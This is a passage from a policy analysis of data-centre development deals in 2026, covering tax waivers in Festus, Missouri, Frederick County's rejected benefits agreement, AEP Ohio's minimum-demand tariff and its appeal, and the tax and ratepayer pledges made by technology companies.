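These totals make the deal look worse for Festus than it is, because CRG pays for the infrastructure at the start, while much of the waived tax would fall due decades from now. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the waived tax in the middle case is worth about $367 million today and the payments about $35 million. The infrastructure would have to cost more than $330 million to make up the difference. Vantage is spending $268 million in Port Washington, including a substation, so CRG's payments and infrastructure spending together could come fairly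 close to the value of the waived tax. But this counts all the infrastructure spending as a public gain, when the city might have made CRG pay for much of it anyway.

The city does better from the deal than schools and other local governments. It expects about 11 percent of the property tax, so it would lose $70 million of the waived $629 million and receive $45 million in community payments from CRG. In the first ten years it would come out ahead, receiving $45 million and losing $31 million. Schools and other local governments would lose the other $559 million. Most of the tax at stake in Saline Township's deal also belonged to other governments.

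It is not clear that CRG needed the waiver. "This agreement is not required for a data center to move forward," Malone told the council, arguing that if it voted no, the city would lose environmental restrictions and a voluntary buyout for nearby homes. The buyout is a real gain, because owners within 1,000 feet can sell at any time from the first permit until three years after the building receives its occupancy permit. The restrictions add less. The Federation of American Scientists found that the noise and lighting limits repeat the city code and that the agreement sets no standards beyond existing law.

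Malone's remark weakens the case for the waiver but doesn't settle it, because CRG still had to find an operator, and operators can choose sites in other states that do not tax their servers.

### The election and the lawsuits

Festus held its municipal election on April 7, eight days after the council's vote. Voters removed all four incumbents on the ballot, according to *A $6 billion investment in Festus, Missouri*, an unsigned website that promotes the project. The mayor had already signed the agreement, so the new members inherited it. In June the council voted 4 to 3 against holding recall elections for the mayor and three council members.

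Opponents have also filed two lawsuits to overturn the city's decisions, alleging that officials broke Missouri's open-meetings law. City emails showed that council members had met CRG in groups too small to count as a public meeting. The city administrator at the time confirmed that the groups were kept small for that reason and said the practice wasn't unusual.

In July, a judge declined to decide one of the cases by default (Carbery, *Judge tells both sides in data center lawsuit to communicate better*). The next hearing, on December 10, could resolve the case without a trial (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*). CRG's president had hoped to start building in November (Carbery, *CRG hopes to begin data center work in November*).

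The plaintiffs want the court to cancel both the agreement and the rezoning of the land. If the court cancelled only the agreement, CRG could still build under the city's ordinary rules, and Festus would lose the payments and the buyout.

### What Frederick County turned down

The developer Catellus plans a data-centre campus at Adamstown, Maryland, on the site of an aluminium smelter idle since 2010. On September 1, 2026, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater announced that Catellus would pay more than $110 million for local projects. The package included $40 million for a community centre and recreation, $30 million for a primary school and $14.5 million for job training, according to Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026). Catellus would also cut its planned floor space by nearly 20 percent and preserve 433 acres as a nature reserve.

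None of that money was for the roads the campus needs. Catellus had already agreed to build or fund road improvements under Frederick County's standing ordinance on public facilities. It would also pay the usual fees to connect to public water and sewers. The county therefore didn't have to offer a tax break to get the roads built, and could bargain for other things.

In return, Catellus wanted protection from changes in the rules. The draft would have stopped the county from rezoning the site for eight years, with a possible five-year extension, except through health, safety or welfare rules that applied countywide. The county also agreed to pay for defending its approvals in court, according to WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M* (2026). If the county broke the agreement, it might have had to return money and pay penalties.

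The draft contained no tax break for the project, but Maryland has a statewide sales tax exemption for data centres that buy at least $5 million of equipment, or $2 million in some areas, according to the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Data Center Maryland Sales and Use Tax Exemption Incentive Program*. Ramirez (2026) reported in *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development* that Governor Wes Moore plans to seek the exemption's repeal.

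Frederick County also had no equipment tax to waive. Catellus promised to support a state law that would let the county tax data centres' business personal property, as Loudoun County does across the Potomac River. That promise could have been worth more to the county than the $110 million, but only if legislators passed the law.

Critics said the protections would limit what future county leaders could do. Fitzwater, who was running for re-election, rejected the agreement on September 14 after hearing residents' concerns, according to *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer* (Gibson, 2026). *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (Frederick Pulse, 2026) reported that Fitzwater also extended a pause on new data-centre applications until July 1, 2027.

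Catellus already has protected development rights on part of the site, so despite the rejection the county may still get data centres there, but without the money or the smaller footprint. The county also gave up a noise limit of 55 decibels at the boundary; industrial zoning allows 70.

But the offer was small for a campus of this size. Catellus forecasts that the finished site would bring the county $215 million a year in taxes and fees, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026), so the package equalled about six months of that forecast revenue. It came to about $8 per square foot of data centre, while St. Louis negotiated $30 per square foot for a much smaller project, with no local tax abatement, according to the City of St. Louis' *Data center permit approved*.

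### How the Frederick water system would have worked

Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, which does not have to be fit to drink. Under the Frederick draft, the county would have built a system to carry treated wastewater to the campus for cooling, and Catellus would have repaid the county's costs.

The system was to supply up to 5.3 million gallons a day. Once it was running, the most drinking water the campus could take would have fallen from 1.5 million gallons a day to 0.3 million:

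(1.5 − 0.3) ÷ 1.5 = 80 percent

The 1.2 million gallons saved each day would supply about 4,000 homes using 300 gallons each. The remaining 0.3 million gallons would presumably have gone to kitchens, toilets and other uses that need clean water.

The 80 percent cut applied only to drinking water. The two supplies together came to a maximum of 5.6 million gallons a day, nearly four times the original drinking-water allocation. Wastewater that evaporates in a cooling tower doesn't return to the river, which is probably one reason the draft required the county to help secure stored water for periods when the Potomac runs low. The arrangement would still have reduced demand on the county's drinking-water plants, which are expensive to expand, and made the developer pay for the alternative.

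The Festus agreement requires CRG to pay for all water and sewer improvements. It leaves open how much water the data centre will use, because it refers to a water plan that the parties will write later and to "advanced cooling technologies" that it does not define.

### Common terms and weak ones

The Federation of American Scientists compared the agreements in Festus and Frederick with those in eight other places. It describes all ten as executed, although Frederick County never signed its draft and St. Louis had only a term sheet. The review is still useful because developers and local governments rarely publish these contracts, and the group had to request many of them under public-records laws.

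Almost all of the agreements cover money, but fewer than half mention lighting or electronic waste. The table shows how many agreements mention each subject, with examples of how much the terms vary.

| Subject | Agreements out of ten | A weak term | A stronger term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, water and sewers | 8 | Marysville, Ohio: both sides will cooperate on roads in a "commercially reasonable manner" | Festus: developer pays for everything |
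| Community payments | 8 | Pima County, Arizona: developer decides what to pay | Lancaster, Pennsylvania: $20 million with a bank guarantee |
| Jobs | 7 | Marysville: 50 jobs as an estimate | Warrenton, Missouri: developer pays more if it creates fewer than 70 |
| Water use | 6 | Festus: a plan to follow | Lancaster: 20,000 gallons a day |
| Noise | 5 | Lancaster: no decibel limit | Frederick draft: 55 decibels |
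| Electronic waste | 2 | Lancaster: a plan to follow | St. Louis: certified recycler |

Vague duties let a developer do very little and still comply. Travis Layton, who opposes the Festus project, counted 19 uses of "weasel words" in its 29-page agreement. Some vagueness is hard to avoid when the developer has not yet found an operator or chosen a cooling system. But a city can still set a maximum for water or noise and let the developer decide how to stay within it, as the Frederick draft did for noise.

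The federation judges the agreements too harshly on jobs. It concludes that none has binding employment requirements, but it also reports that missing a jobs target would mean extra payments in lieu of taxes (PILOTs) for Warrenton's developer and a smaller tax break in El Paso, Texas.

The more serious weakness is that many payments depend on tax breaks worth far more. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will receive $18 million for a community fund and rebate an estimated $529 million in property tax, so the fund equals about 3 percent of the rebate. By the federation's reasoning, the local government breaks even only if the fund equals the whole tax break. That test is too strict if the project would have gone elsewhere without the tax break, but an advertised payment can still mean little unless it is compared with the tax break.

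In Warrenton, a $30 million payment for emergency services depends on the state approving a sales tax exemption. If Missouri ended its exemption before approving the project, the county's emergency services board could lose that money. Terms like these give local officials a reason to defend a state tax break that costs their town little.

Warrenton also plans to issue $85 billion in bonds, or about $10 million per resident, mostly as a legal device to exempt the developer's equipment from property tax. The city takes ownership of the equipment, which makes it exempt, and leases it back to the developer. The federation treats the $85 billion figure as alarming, but bonds of this kind are normally repayable only from the company's lease payments. The figure therefore better indicates how much equipment could escape tax than how much the town could owe.

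### How a local government can enforce the terms

Marysville waives all property tax on new buildings for 15 years, but if the data centre stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to the full tax for the year it closed and the two years before. If the waiver were worth $10 million a year and the site closed in year ten, the city could recover at most $30 million of the $100 million it had waived. The city would also have a claim on the property, similar to a mortgage, which matters if the owner has run out of money.

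A rebate is easier to enforce because the company pays its tax first and the city returns part of it later. If the company breaks its promises, the city can keep the money. El Paso can reduce its rebate payments if the operator employs fewer than 50 people.

The developer in St. Louis must pay $15,000 for every $100,000 by which yearly tax revenue falls short of the forecast. The penalty gives the developer a reason to forecast honestly but doesn't guarantee the revenue. If revenue fell $10 million short, the developer would owe $1.5 million and the city would still be short $8.5 million.

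A letter of credit backs Lancaster's $20 million. This is a bank's promise to pay if the developer does not. The developer pays the bank a fee, and the bank takes on the risk that the developer goes bankrupt. This is especially useful when a developer sets up a separate company for each project, because that company may own little besides an unfinished building.

A local government can also collect money before construction starts. DeKalb, Illinois, takes a security deposit before the developer begins work on roads, water or sewers. The deposit should help pay to finish a sewer if the developer abandons it. Frederick County would have had less protection, because it would have built the reclaimed-water system itself and billed Catellus as it went along. For a large project, collecting the money in advance is safer for the government than being reimbursed, but it makes the site less attractive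 to a developer that hasn't yet signed a tenant.

A city or county can lose these protections if the developer sells the project. Marysville's developer can transfer its agreement to an affiliate or a buyer of its assets without the city's approval, and is no longer liable once it gives notice. Frederick's stricter draft required the county's written approval for a transfer and bound every later owner of the land.

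Courts can also remove terms. In November a judge struck out some of the renewable-energy requirements for the St. Louis project at the developer's request (Mansouri, 2026, *Judge throws out some renewable energy requirements for Midtown St. Louis data center*). Pima County's agreement has a clause that keeps the rest of the contract in force if a court rejects its renewable-energy commitment.

Nobody knows how well the terms for closing a data centre will work. Several people the federation interviewed could not name one that had shut down. St. Louis requires a plan for dismantling the site only after it has been vacant for more than a year, by which time the owner may have no money to carry it out. One local official recommended approving that plan at the same time as the data centre, while the developer still needs the government's permission. The federation advises against tax breaks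 that last more than five years without a chance to renegotiate, and the one in Festus would last 25 years.

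## How Ohio's largest utility charges data centres for the power they reserve

Festus made its developer promise to pay for its own power infrastructure, but the city doesn't set the electric utility's prices. State regulators usually do. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a large-load tariff for AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, that requires big new data centres to pay for up to 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it.

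### Who pays for unused capacity

A utility starts building lines and substations years before a large customer starts drawing power, and it sizes them for the load the customer says it will need. If the customer uses less or never arrives, the utility can ask regulators to let it recover the cost from its other customers (Faivre and Cen, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Suppose a utility's lines cost $600 million a year, which its customers cover by paying $75 a year for each kilowatt of 8,000 megawatts of capacity. A data centre asks for 1,000 megawatts, and the utility spends another $60 million a year on new lines.

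| Capacity the data centre pays for | Yearly charge per kilowatt for every customer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | $73.3 |
| 850 MW | $74.6 |
| 600 MW | $76.7 |
| None | $82.5 |

In this example, other customers gain if the data centre pays for more than 800 megawatts and lose if it pays for less. A minimum demand charge of 85 percent would protect them even if the data centre never used any power, while a minimum of 60 percent would not.

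Local officials in Ohio decide on land use and tax abatements, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), a fact sheet from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for household customers. Only the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) regulates public utility service. The main exceptions are cities that own their electric utility. Many towns share the same lines and pay the same rates, so a city that bargained for itself could leave its neighbours with the cost.

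AEP Ohio delivers electricity, but its customers can choose who supplies it, so the tariff covers power lines and substations. Meta's contracts with Entergy in Louisiana also have to cover new power stations.

### How the regulator chose between two plans

Central Ohio used about 4,000 megawatts at its peak in 2023. AEP Ohio had already signed agreements to connect another 4,000 megawatts of data centres by 2030, and developers were proposing 30,000 more, according to testimony reported by News From The States. The utility stopped accepting new data centres. In May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a tariff that would require data centres to pay for 90 to 95 percent of their projected demand for ten years, according to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*.

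Two groups then negotiated rival settlements, which PUCO (2025) lists. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the Data Center Coalition and a manufacturers' group backed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the Consumers' Counsel and Walmart backed a stricter one. The commission adopted the stricter plan 5–0 on July 9, 2025, and the plan took effect two weeks later. The commission also told AEP Ohio to start connecting data centres again.

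### What a new data centre must promise

The current version of the tariff is in the utility's rate book, AEP Ohio (2026), which it files under the commission's orders.

| Term | Requirement for new data centres |
|---|---|
| Size | More than 25 megawatts at one site, or across sites with common ownership |
| Ramp-up | Up to four years, reserving at least 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent of full capacity |
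| Contract length | Ramp-up plus eight years, so up to 12 years |
| Minimum demand charge | 60 to 85 percent of reserved capacity, depending on size |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges, after at least five years at full capacity |

The widely reported 85 percent applies in full only to large data centres. For a reservation of 25 to 75 megawatts, the minimum is 15 megawatts plus 85 percent of everything above 25. Beyond 75 megawatts, each extra megawatt counts in full until the minimum reaches 85 percent of the whole reservation:

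57.5 + (C − 75) = 0.85 × C, so C ≈ 117 megawatts

A 50-megawatt data centre therefore pays for at least 72.5 percent of the power it reserves, and a 100-megawatt one pays for at least 82.5 percent. If a data centre has used more than it reserved, its minimum can also rise to 85 percent of its highest billed demand in the past 11 months.

A company can leave its contract only after five of the eight years at full capacity, and it must pay an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges. Leaving at that point costs as much as staying for the remaining three years and using no power. A company can save money by transferring up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, if the other company pays the transfer costs and posts its own collateral.

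A company doesn't have to post collateral if it has strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the required collateral. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft should usually qualify. Other companies must provide cash, a bank's letter of credit, or a guarantee from a parent or affiliate that meets the same tests. The required collateral falls by one year's minimum charges for each year the company pays on time.

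A separate agreement protects the utility before the power is on. A customer that cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, must repay all construction costs, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*. Data centres that signed contracts before the tariff took effect keep a 60 percent minimum and their old contract terms, unless they expand by more than 25 megawatts.

### A 500-megawatt data centre that uses 200

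A data centre of this size would connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system. At the rates in force in September 2026, it pays $6.74 a month for each kilowatt of billed demand. If it reserves 500 megawatts but its demand peaks at 200, the minimum is:

500,000 kW × 0.85 × $6.74 = $2.86 million a month

| How the utility bills it | Billed demand | Monthly charge | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
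| Actual demand only | 200 MW | $1.35 million | $16.2 million |
| 60 percent minimum, for older contracts | 300 MW | $2.02 million | $24.3 million |
| 85 percent minimum, for new contracts | 425 MW | $2.86 million | $34.4 million |
| Full use of the reservation | 500 MW | $3.37 million | $40.4 million |

The new minimum costs the company $10.1 million a year more than the old one, and $18.2 million more than paying only for its actual demand. Fixed charges add $26,800 a month. The table leaves out the cost of the electricity itself and small charges that vary with usage.

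The minimum has little effect at first, because in the first year of a four-year ramp-up this data centre would have to pay for 212.5 megawatts, barely more than it uses. Over 12 years, its minimum charges would total about $377 million. A developer without strong credit would therefore need about $188 million of collateral when it signed, and the exit fee would be $104 million.

### How far requests fell

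Before the tariff, 50 customers had enquired about more than 30,000 megawatts of power from AEP Ohio, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks* gives later figures from a letter the utility sent PUCO in February 2026.

| Stage | Capacity |
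|---|---|
| Enquiries before the tariff | More than 30,000 MW |
| Requests for a formal study, at 36 sites | 13,023 MW |
| Signed contracts | 5,642 MW |

The utility says the tariff filtered out "more speculative or uncertain" projects, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The evidence supports this claim well for the first drop but less well for the second.

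To stay in the queue, a developer had to control a site and pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for a study. A developer with a serious plan for a billion-dollar building would not give up its place to save $100,000. Developers also often ask several utilities about the same project, so some of the missing 17,000 megawatts probably counted the same buildings more than once. Some developers may have withdrawn because they had already read the contract terms, but they could have stayed in the queue cheaply.

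The drop from 13,023 to 5,642 megawatts is harder to interpret. By then applicants had learned from the studies whether they would have to wait for new regional lines, and AEP Ohio warned that its dates for those lines were rough estimates. A company with a real project might have left because it couldn't get power soon enough. Others may have been unable to provide the collateral. A developer that plans to build first and find a tenant later is speculative to the utility, but its data centre might well have been built and used.

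The minimum charge itself is unlikely to have driven away the largest technology companies. A 500-megawatt data centre would cost about $15 billion, including servers, at the same cost per megawatt as Oracle's campus in Saline Township. Twelve years of minimum charges would equal about 2.5 percent of that cost, and a company that used its full reservation would owe nothing extra.

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff could push growth to other states. The signed contracts suggest that plenty of demand remains, since the 4,842 megawatts in central Ohio alone exceed the area's 2023 peak demand. AEP's chief executive also cited a 10-gigawatt project at Piketon, in southern Ohio, as an example of the growth behind the company's $78 billion investment plan, WYSU (2026) reported. The project is weaker evidence because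 the Trump administration promoted it, so its developers may not have chosen freely among states. A better test would be whether the applicants that dropped out built elsewhere.

The tariff probably covers less than half of the coming load. WOWO reported that AEP Ohio expects about 18,000 megawatts of projects by 2035, including those under earlier contracts. If all of these projects are data centres, more than two-thirds of that capacity comes from contracts signed before the tariff.

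### The objections and the appeal

The Data Center Coalition was "very disappointed" with the decision, according to WYSU (2025). The technology companies wanted lighter commitments, but the Ohio Consumers' Counsel says their plan would have shifted more costs to households. PUCO replied that the tariff protects other customers from paying for underused lines while letting the industry grow. One commissioner called the tariff a suitable answer to a problem specific to central Ohio, according to the minutes of the vote, PUCO (2025).

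PUCO upheld its decision in September 2025, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association appealed to the state's Supreme Court that November. The association argues in *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) that the tariff unfairly discriminates against heavy users of power and sets a precedent for charging factories the same way. Scioto Post reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft appealed too, although other accounts name only the association. The case was still before the court in March 2026, according to The Center Square's *Power company's data center tariffs before Ohio Supreme Court* (2026).

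The manufacturers are right that AEP Ohio treats factories and data centres differently. A factory that reserves 100 megawatts must pay for a minimum of about 60 megawatts and can sign a contract for as little as one year. A data centre that reserves the same amount must pay for at least 82.5 megawatts and sign a contract for at least eight years. PUCO can justify the difference by the number of data centres that want to connect at once, but a factory that closed early would leave the same lines unused. A tariff that applied to every customer above a certain size would be fairer, though it would also put large factories under the same terms as data centres, as the manufacturers fear.

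Their complaint about the evidence is less persuasive. They say AEP Ohio's 30,000-megawatt forecast was speculative from the start. The later drop in requests showed they were right, but a speculative forecast is also a good reason to ask for firm commitments before building. According to Mahoning Matters, AEP Ohio said it was "confused" by the appeal because the tariff protects manufacturers from other companies' costs.

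The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also objects that AEP profits from the tariff. Its *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) quotes the company telling investors that contractual minimums were helping to raise revenue. A utility earns a return on the lines it builds, so AEP does gain from contracts that justify building more. But if it would have built the lines anyway, the minimum payments should reduce what other customers owe.

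### What the tariff doesn't cover

A new data centre pays directly for equipment that serves only its own site. For the shared network, it pays the same rate per kilowatt as other large customers, regardless of how much the shared upgrades it needs cost. If a 500-megawatt data centre needed $400 million of new shared lines, and the utility had to collect 12 percent of that each year, the lines would cost $48 million a year. The data centre's minimum charge would cover $34.4 million of that, and other customers would have to pay the remaining $13.6 million. The lines would also probably outlast the data centre's 12-year contract by decades.

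Ohioans also help pay for lines in other states. PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, spreads some of the cost of its largest lines across the whole region. It approved more than $5 billion of projects to help meet growing demand around northern Virginia and Washington, according to Power Magazine. AEP Ohio passes its transmission costs on to all its customers, and the Ohio Supreme Court rejected a challenge to that charge, according to Court News Ohio's *Court Rejects Challenge to AEP Ohio Electric Service Plan*.

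The tariff has even less effect on the price of electricity itself. At AEP Ohio's 2026 rates, a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and buys the utility's default supply pays about $193, before smaller charges:

| Part of the bill | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Local distribution | $48.27 |
| Transmission | $43.44 |
| Electricity | $75.08 |
| Generating capacity | $26.59 |

The tariff mainly protects the transmission charge, which is 22 percent of this bill. Electricity and generating capacity make up 53 percent. Capacity charges pay power stations to be available when demand is highest, and PJM sets the price by auction. If data centres raise demand faster than companies build power stations, every customer in the region pays more, even if the data centres use everything they reserved.

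PUCO dealt with one part of this problem in August 2026. Customers who don't choose a supplier get default power that AEP Ohio buys at auction, and a large data centre that suddenly joined them could raise the price for everyone. Data centres must now give 180 days' notice, and AEP Ohio will buy their power in separate auctions, according to The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026). The order protects other default customers from the cost of serving those data centres, but the data centres' demand can still raise prices across the region.

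### How much data centres have raised household bills

According to Faivre and Cen, AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of data centres. Most of the increase probably came from PJM's capacity price, which rose that month from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. That adds about $22 a month for a home that draws 3 kilowatts at peak times.

PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly two-thirds of that auction's cost to data centres, including some not yet built. That share comes to roughly $15 a month for the same home. The estimate assumes that the same power stations would have been available without the data centres, so it may be somewhat too high.

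Other research has found that growing demand can keep prices down. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that states where electricity use grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Similarly, in the earlier example, everyone's rate falls when the data centre pays for all 1,000 megawatts. The two findings are compatible because new customers help pay for a grid with spare capacity but raise prices when power is scarce. The study also ends before PJM's price jump.

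*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews several studies from 2026 that compare counties with and without data centres, and reports that they find electricity prices rise where data centres arrive. County comparisons are a poor way to measure the full effect, because a utility usually charges the same household rates throughout its territory and PJM's prices affect 13 states. A price increase that reaches both groups of counties doesn't show up in the comparison.

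Ma's results suggest that local power supply has responded slowly. When a county's data-centre floor space grew 2.7-fold, companies there added only about 3 megawatts more generating capacity. The power could have come from elsewhere, so this doesn't prove a shortage.

Data centres have probably added noticeably to household bills in PJM's region since mid-2025, perhaps $15 a month for a typical home. Elsewhere, their effect appears to range from an increase to a small saving. Ohio's tariff came too late to affect the June 2025 increase and would have prevented little of it even if it had come earlier.

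Five data-centre companies have since put $8.4 million toward AEP Ohio customers' bills. The money will reach only about 21,000 people, according to *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026). Each would receive about $385, enough to cover the $27 monthly increase for 14 months.

### Other tariffs and federal connection rules

Virginia's regulator approved a tariff in November 2025 that covers more of the cost than Ohio's. From 2027, Dominion Energy's new customers of 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts. They will pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generating capacity. Dominion owns power stations, so its other customers could otherwise have to pay for unused plants as well as unused lines. Virginia's electricity tax, by contrast, raises money for the state budget.

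Kentucky Power, another AEP company, proposed stricter terms for fewer customers in a case from early 2025. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission, the plan applied to any customer of at least 150 megawatts and included a 20-year contract and a minimum bill based on 90 percent of the customer's highest demand. A size threshold avoids the manufacturers' complaint about discrimination, but a threshold this high would miss many data centres that Ohio's terms cover.

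Utilities can also negotiate a contract with a single customer. In April 2026 the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) ruled on one between Google and Indiana Michigan Power, the AEP company that serves New Carlisle. The contract covers the supply of clean generating capacity and reductions in Google's demand when the grid is under strain. Unlike a minimum charge for power lines, this kind of contract can address the shortage that raises capacity prices.

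In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, to consider standard procedures for connecting customers with loads above 20 megawatts. Under the proposal, these customers would pay the full cost of the network upgrades they need. In the earlier example, the data centre would pay for all $400 million of new lines, and other customers would not have to make up the $13.6 million a year. States object to losing control over who connects to the grid. The rule also would not stop a data centre's demand from raising the price of electricity.

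## Pledges by technology companies to pay full taxes and power costs

New data centres that want power from AEP Ohio must by law accept the terms of Ohio's tariff. In 2026 the largest technology companies also voluntarily promised to pay for their own power, and Microsoft and Google made promises about local property tax. None of these promises covers state sales tax exemptions, which cost Georgia, Ohio and Virginia each roughly $2 billion or more a year.

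### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft announced its plan for the United States on January 13, 2026, in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). "We won't ask local municipalities to reduce their local property tax rates," it wrote, promising to pay its "full and fair share." Microsoft also said it would no longer pursue local tax breaks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *As Georgians push back on data centers, Microsoft pitches local benefits* (2026). The second pledge matters because a promise about rates alone means little when an abatement usually leaves the tax rate unchanged and waives part of the bill.

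Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres. It also said it would pay for the transmission and substation improvements the centres need. Regulators set the rates, but their job is easier when a large customer asks to pay more.

Microsoft promised to put more water back into each local district than it withdraws, partly by repairing leaks and restoring wetlands. It also aims to cut water-use intensity, usually measured as water used per unit of electricity, by 40 percent by 2030 at the data centres it owns. If those data centres doubled their electricity use by then, they would use 20 percent more water in total even if Microsoft met this target.

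Microsoft's promise to create jobs for residents has no hiring target and consists mainly of training, including a partnership with the building trades unions. The company expects to have more than 650 employees and contractors at its data centres in Washington state by the end of 2027. It has built more than 20 data centres in and around the town of Quincy alone, which works out to about 30 people per data centre.

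### What the promise leaves out

The plan applies to data centres that Microsoft will "build, own, and operate", which excludes buildings it rents from other developers. The tax promise concerns what Microsoft will ask for when it buys land or proposes a data centre, so the company could keep abatements it already had. The plan makes no commitment on sales tax, and since 2013 Microsoft has been on the Texas Comptroller's *Data Center Lists* of businesses registered for that state's exemption.

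In Georgia, Microsoft later went further than it had promised. It confirmed in August 2026 that it was cancelling older property tax breaks near Atlanta, according to Hansen's *Microsoft works to unwind tax breaks for its metro Atlanta data centers* (2026). The cancellations do not affect buildings it leases, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Microsoft aims to void property tax breaks for its data centers* (2026).

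| Location | Year granted | Original value | Is Microsoft giving it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmetto | 2020 | $14.6 million | Yes |
| East Point | 2021 | $17.1 million | Yes |
| Douglas County | | Not public | Yes |
| Union City, built by EdgeConnex | 2024 | $75 million | No |

Georgia's abatements usually shrink each year until the owner pays the full tax after ten years. If the savings shrink by the same amount each year and began in the year of the grant, the last four years of the Palmetto abatement are worth $2.7 million and the last five years of the East Point abatement are worth $4.7 million. These figures are consistent with Hansen's estimate that Microsoft will pay several million dollars more.

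The Union City tax break is worth more than twice the original value of the Palmetto and East Point breaks combined. The developer EdgeConnex applied for it, and nobody mentioned Microsoft at a public meeting on the request. But Microsoft owned the land at the time and confirmed to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would use the building. A similar arrangement today would arguably not break Microsoft's promise under the January plan.

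Sales tax matters even more. At the national average rate of 7.52 percent, an exemption on $420 million of servers saves as much as the Palmetto and East Point abatements were originally worth. As the Fulton County commission voted unanimously to oppose new tax breaks for data centres, commissioner Bridget Thorne said Microsoft had given back its local tax break because "the state incentives were good enough for them". Hansen (2026) reports in *Fulton leaders to development authorities* that the resolution only urges the county's development authorities to stop granting tax breaks to data centres.

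### How the other companies' promises compare

In *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money*, Levy and Huamani (2026) compared the four largest builders' promises in October. Only Microsoft and Google had made commitments on local tax. The table adds OpenAI's statement from March.

| Company | Property tax | Electricity | Money for host communities |
|---|---|---|---|
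| Microsoft | Won't seek local reductions for data centres it builds, owns and operates | Rates that cover its full cost | Training and grants, with no overall total |
| Google | Full tax on land and buildings at new campuses | All the power it uses and the infrastructure it makes necessary | $1 billion by the end of 2027 |
| Amazon | None reported | Its own energy infrastructure | $1 billion in the coming years |
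| Meta | None reported | White House pledge | $1 billion in the coming years |
| OpenAI | None reported | "Paying our own way on energy" | None reported |

Anthropic made a separate commitment on electricity costs in February 2026 but is not among the companies that signed the White House pledge.

Google's tax promise is narrower than Microsoft's because it covers only real property (land and buildings). Tax on real property is the whole property tax bill in Ohio and Wisconsin, which don't tax servers as property, but it may be less than half the bill in Virginia or Missouri. Neither company's promise clearly rules out a tax-increment financing (TIF) deal like Vantage's in Port Washington.

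The community funds are small compared with the companies' capital spending, though they are large sums for small towns. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend more than $600 billion on capital projects in 2026. The three $1 billion funds total about 0.5% of that, and the companies will spend them over more than one year. Amazon's fund is about half the $1.9 billion that St. Joseph County's development director expected the company to save at New Carlisle over 35 years.

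Amazon, Google and Microsoft also say they have stopped requiring officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, while Meta is reviewing its use of them. This could help local governments bargain. In Louisiana, legislators had to vote on Meta's tax break without knowing which company had asked for it.

### The White House pledge

Seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4, 2026: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They made five commitments, according to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026):

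- Build, bring or buy new power supply to meet their demand, and pay its full cost.
- Pay for all the new power lines and network upgrades their data centres require.
- Negotiate separate electricity rates and pay them whether or not they use the power.
- Hire and train local workers.
- Work with grid operators and, where possible, offer their backup generators during shortages.

The pledge does not cover taxes. On electricity it is ambitious, since companies agree to pay the full cost "no matter what". If they brought enough new power stations into service on time, they would also prevent the kind of shortages that raised household bills in Ohio, something AEP Ohio's tariff can't do. But the pledge sets no deadline for new supply and no minimum bill or contract length. A company could claim to meet the third commitment with a minimum demand charge of either 60 or 85 percent, although the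 lower charge can leave other customers paying more.

The pledge has no penalties, audits or reporting requirements. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), President Trump declared that the commitments carry out national policy and recorded that seven companies had accepted them. The proclamation creates no obligation enforceable by households or utilities. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which supports the pledge, praised its "voluntary nature" in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

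In July the White House extended the pledge to governors, utilities and developers. Twenty-three governors, all Republicans, promised to implement its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions", according to the July version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). By November more than 300 organisations had joined. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page presents this as an answer to sceptics who had pointed out that companies don't set power prices. This only partly answers them, because state utility commissions make most of those pricing decisions and governors can't simply instruct them. Louisiana's commissioners, for example, are elected separately.

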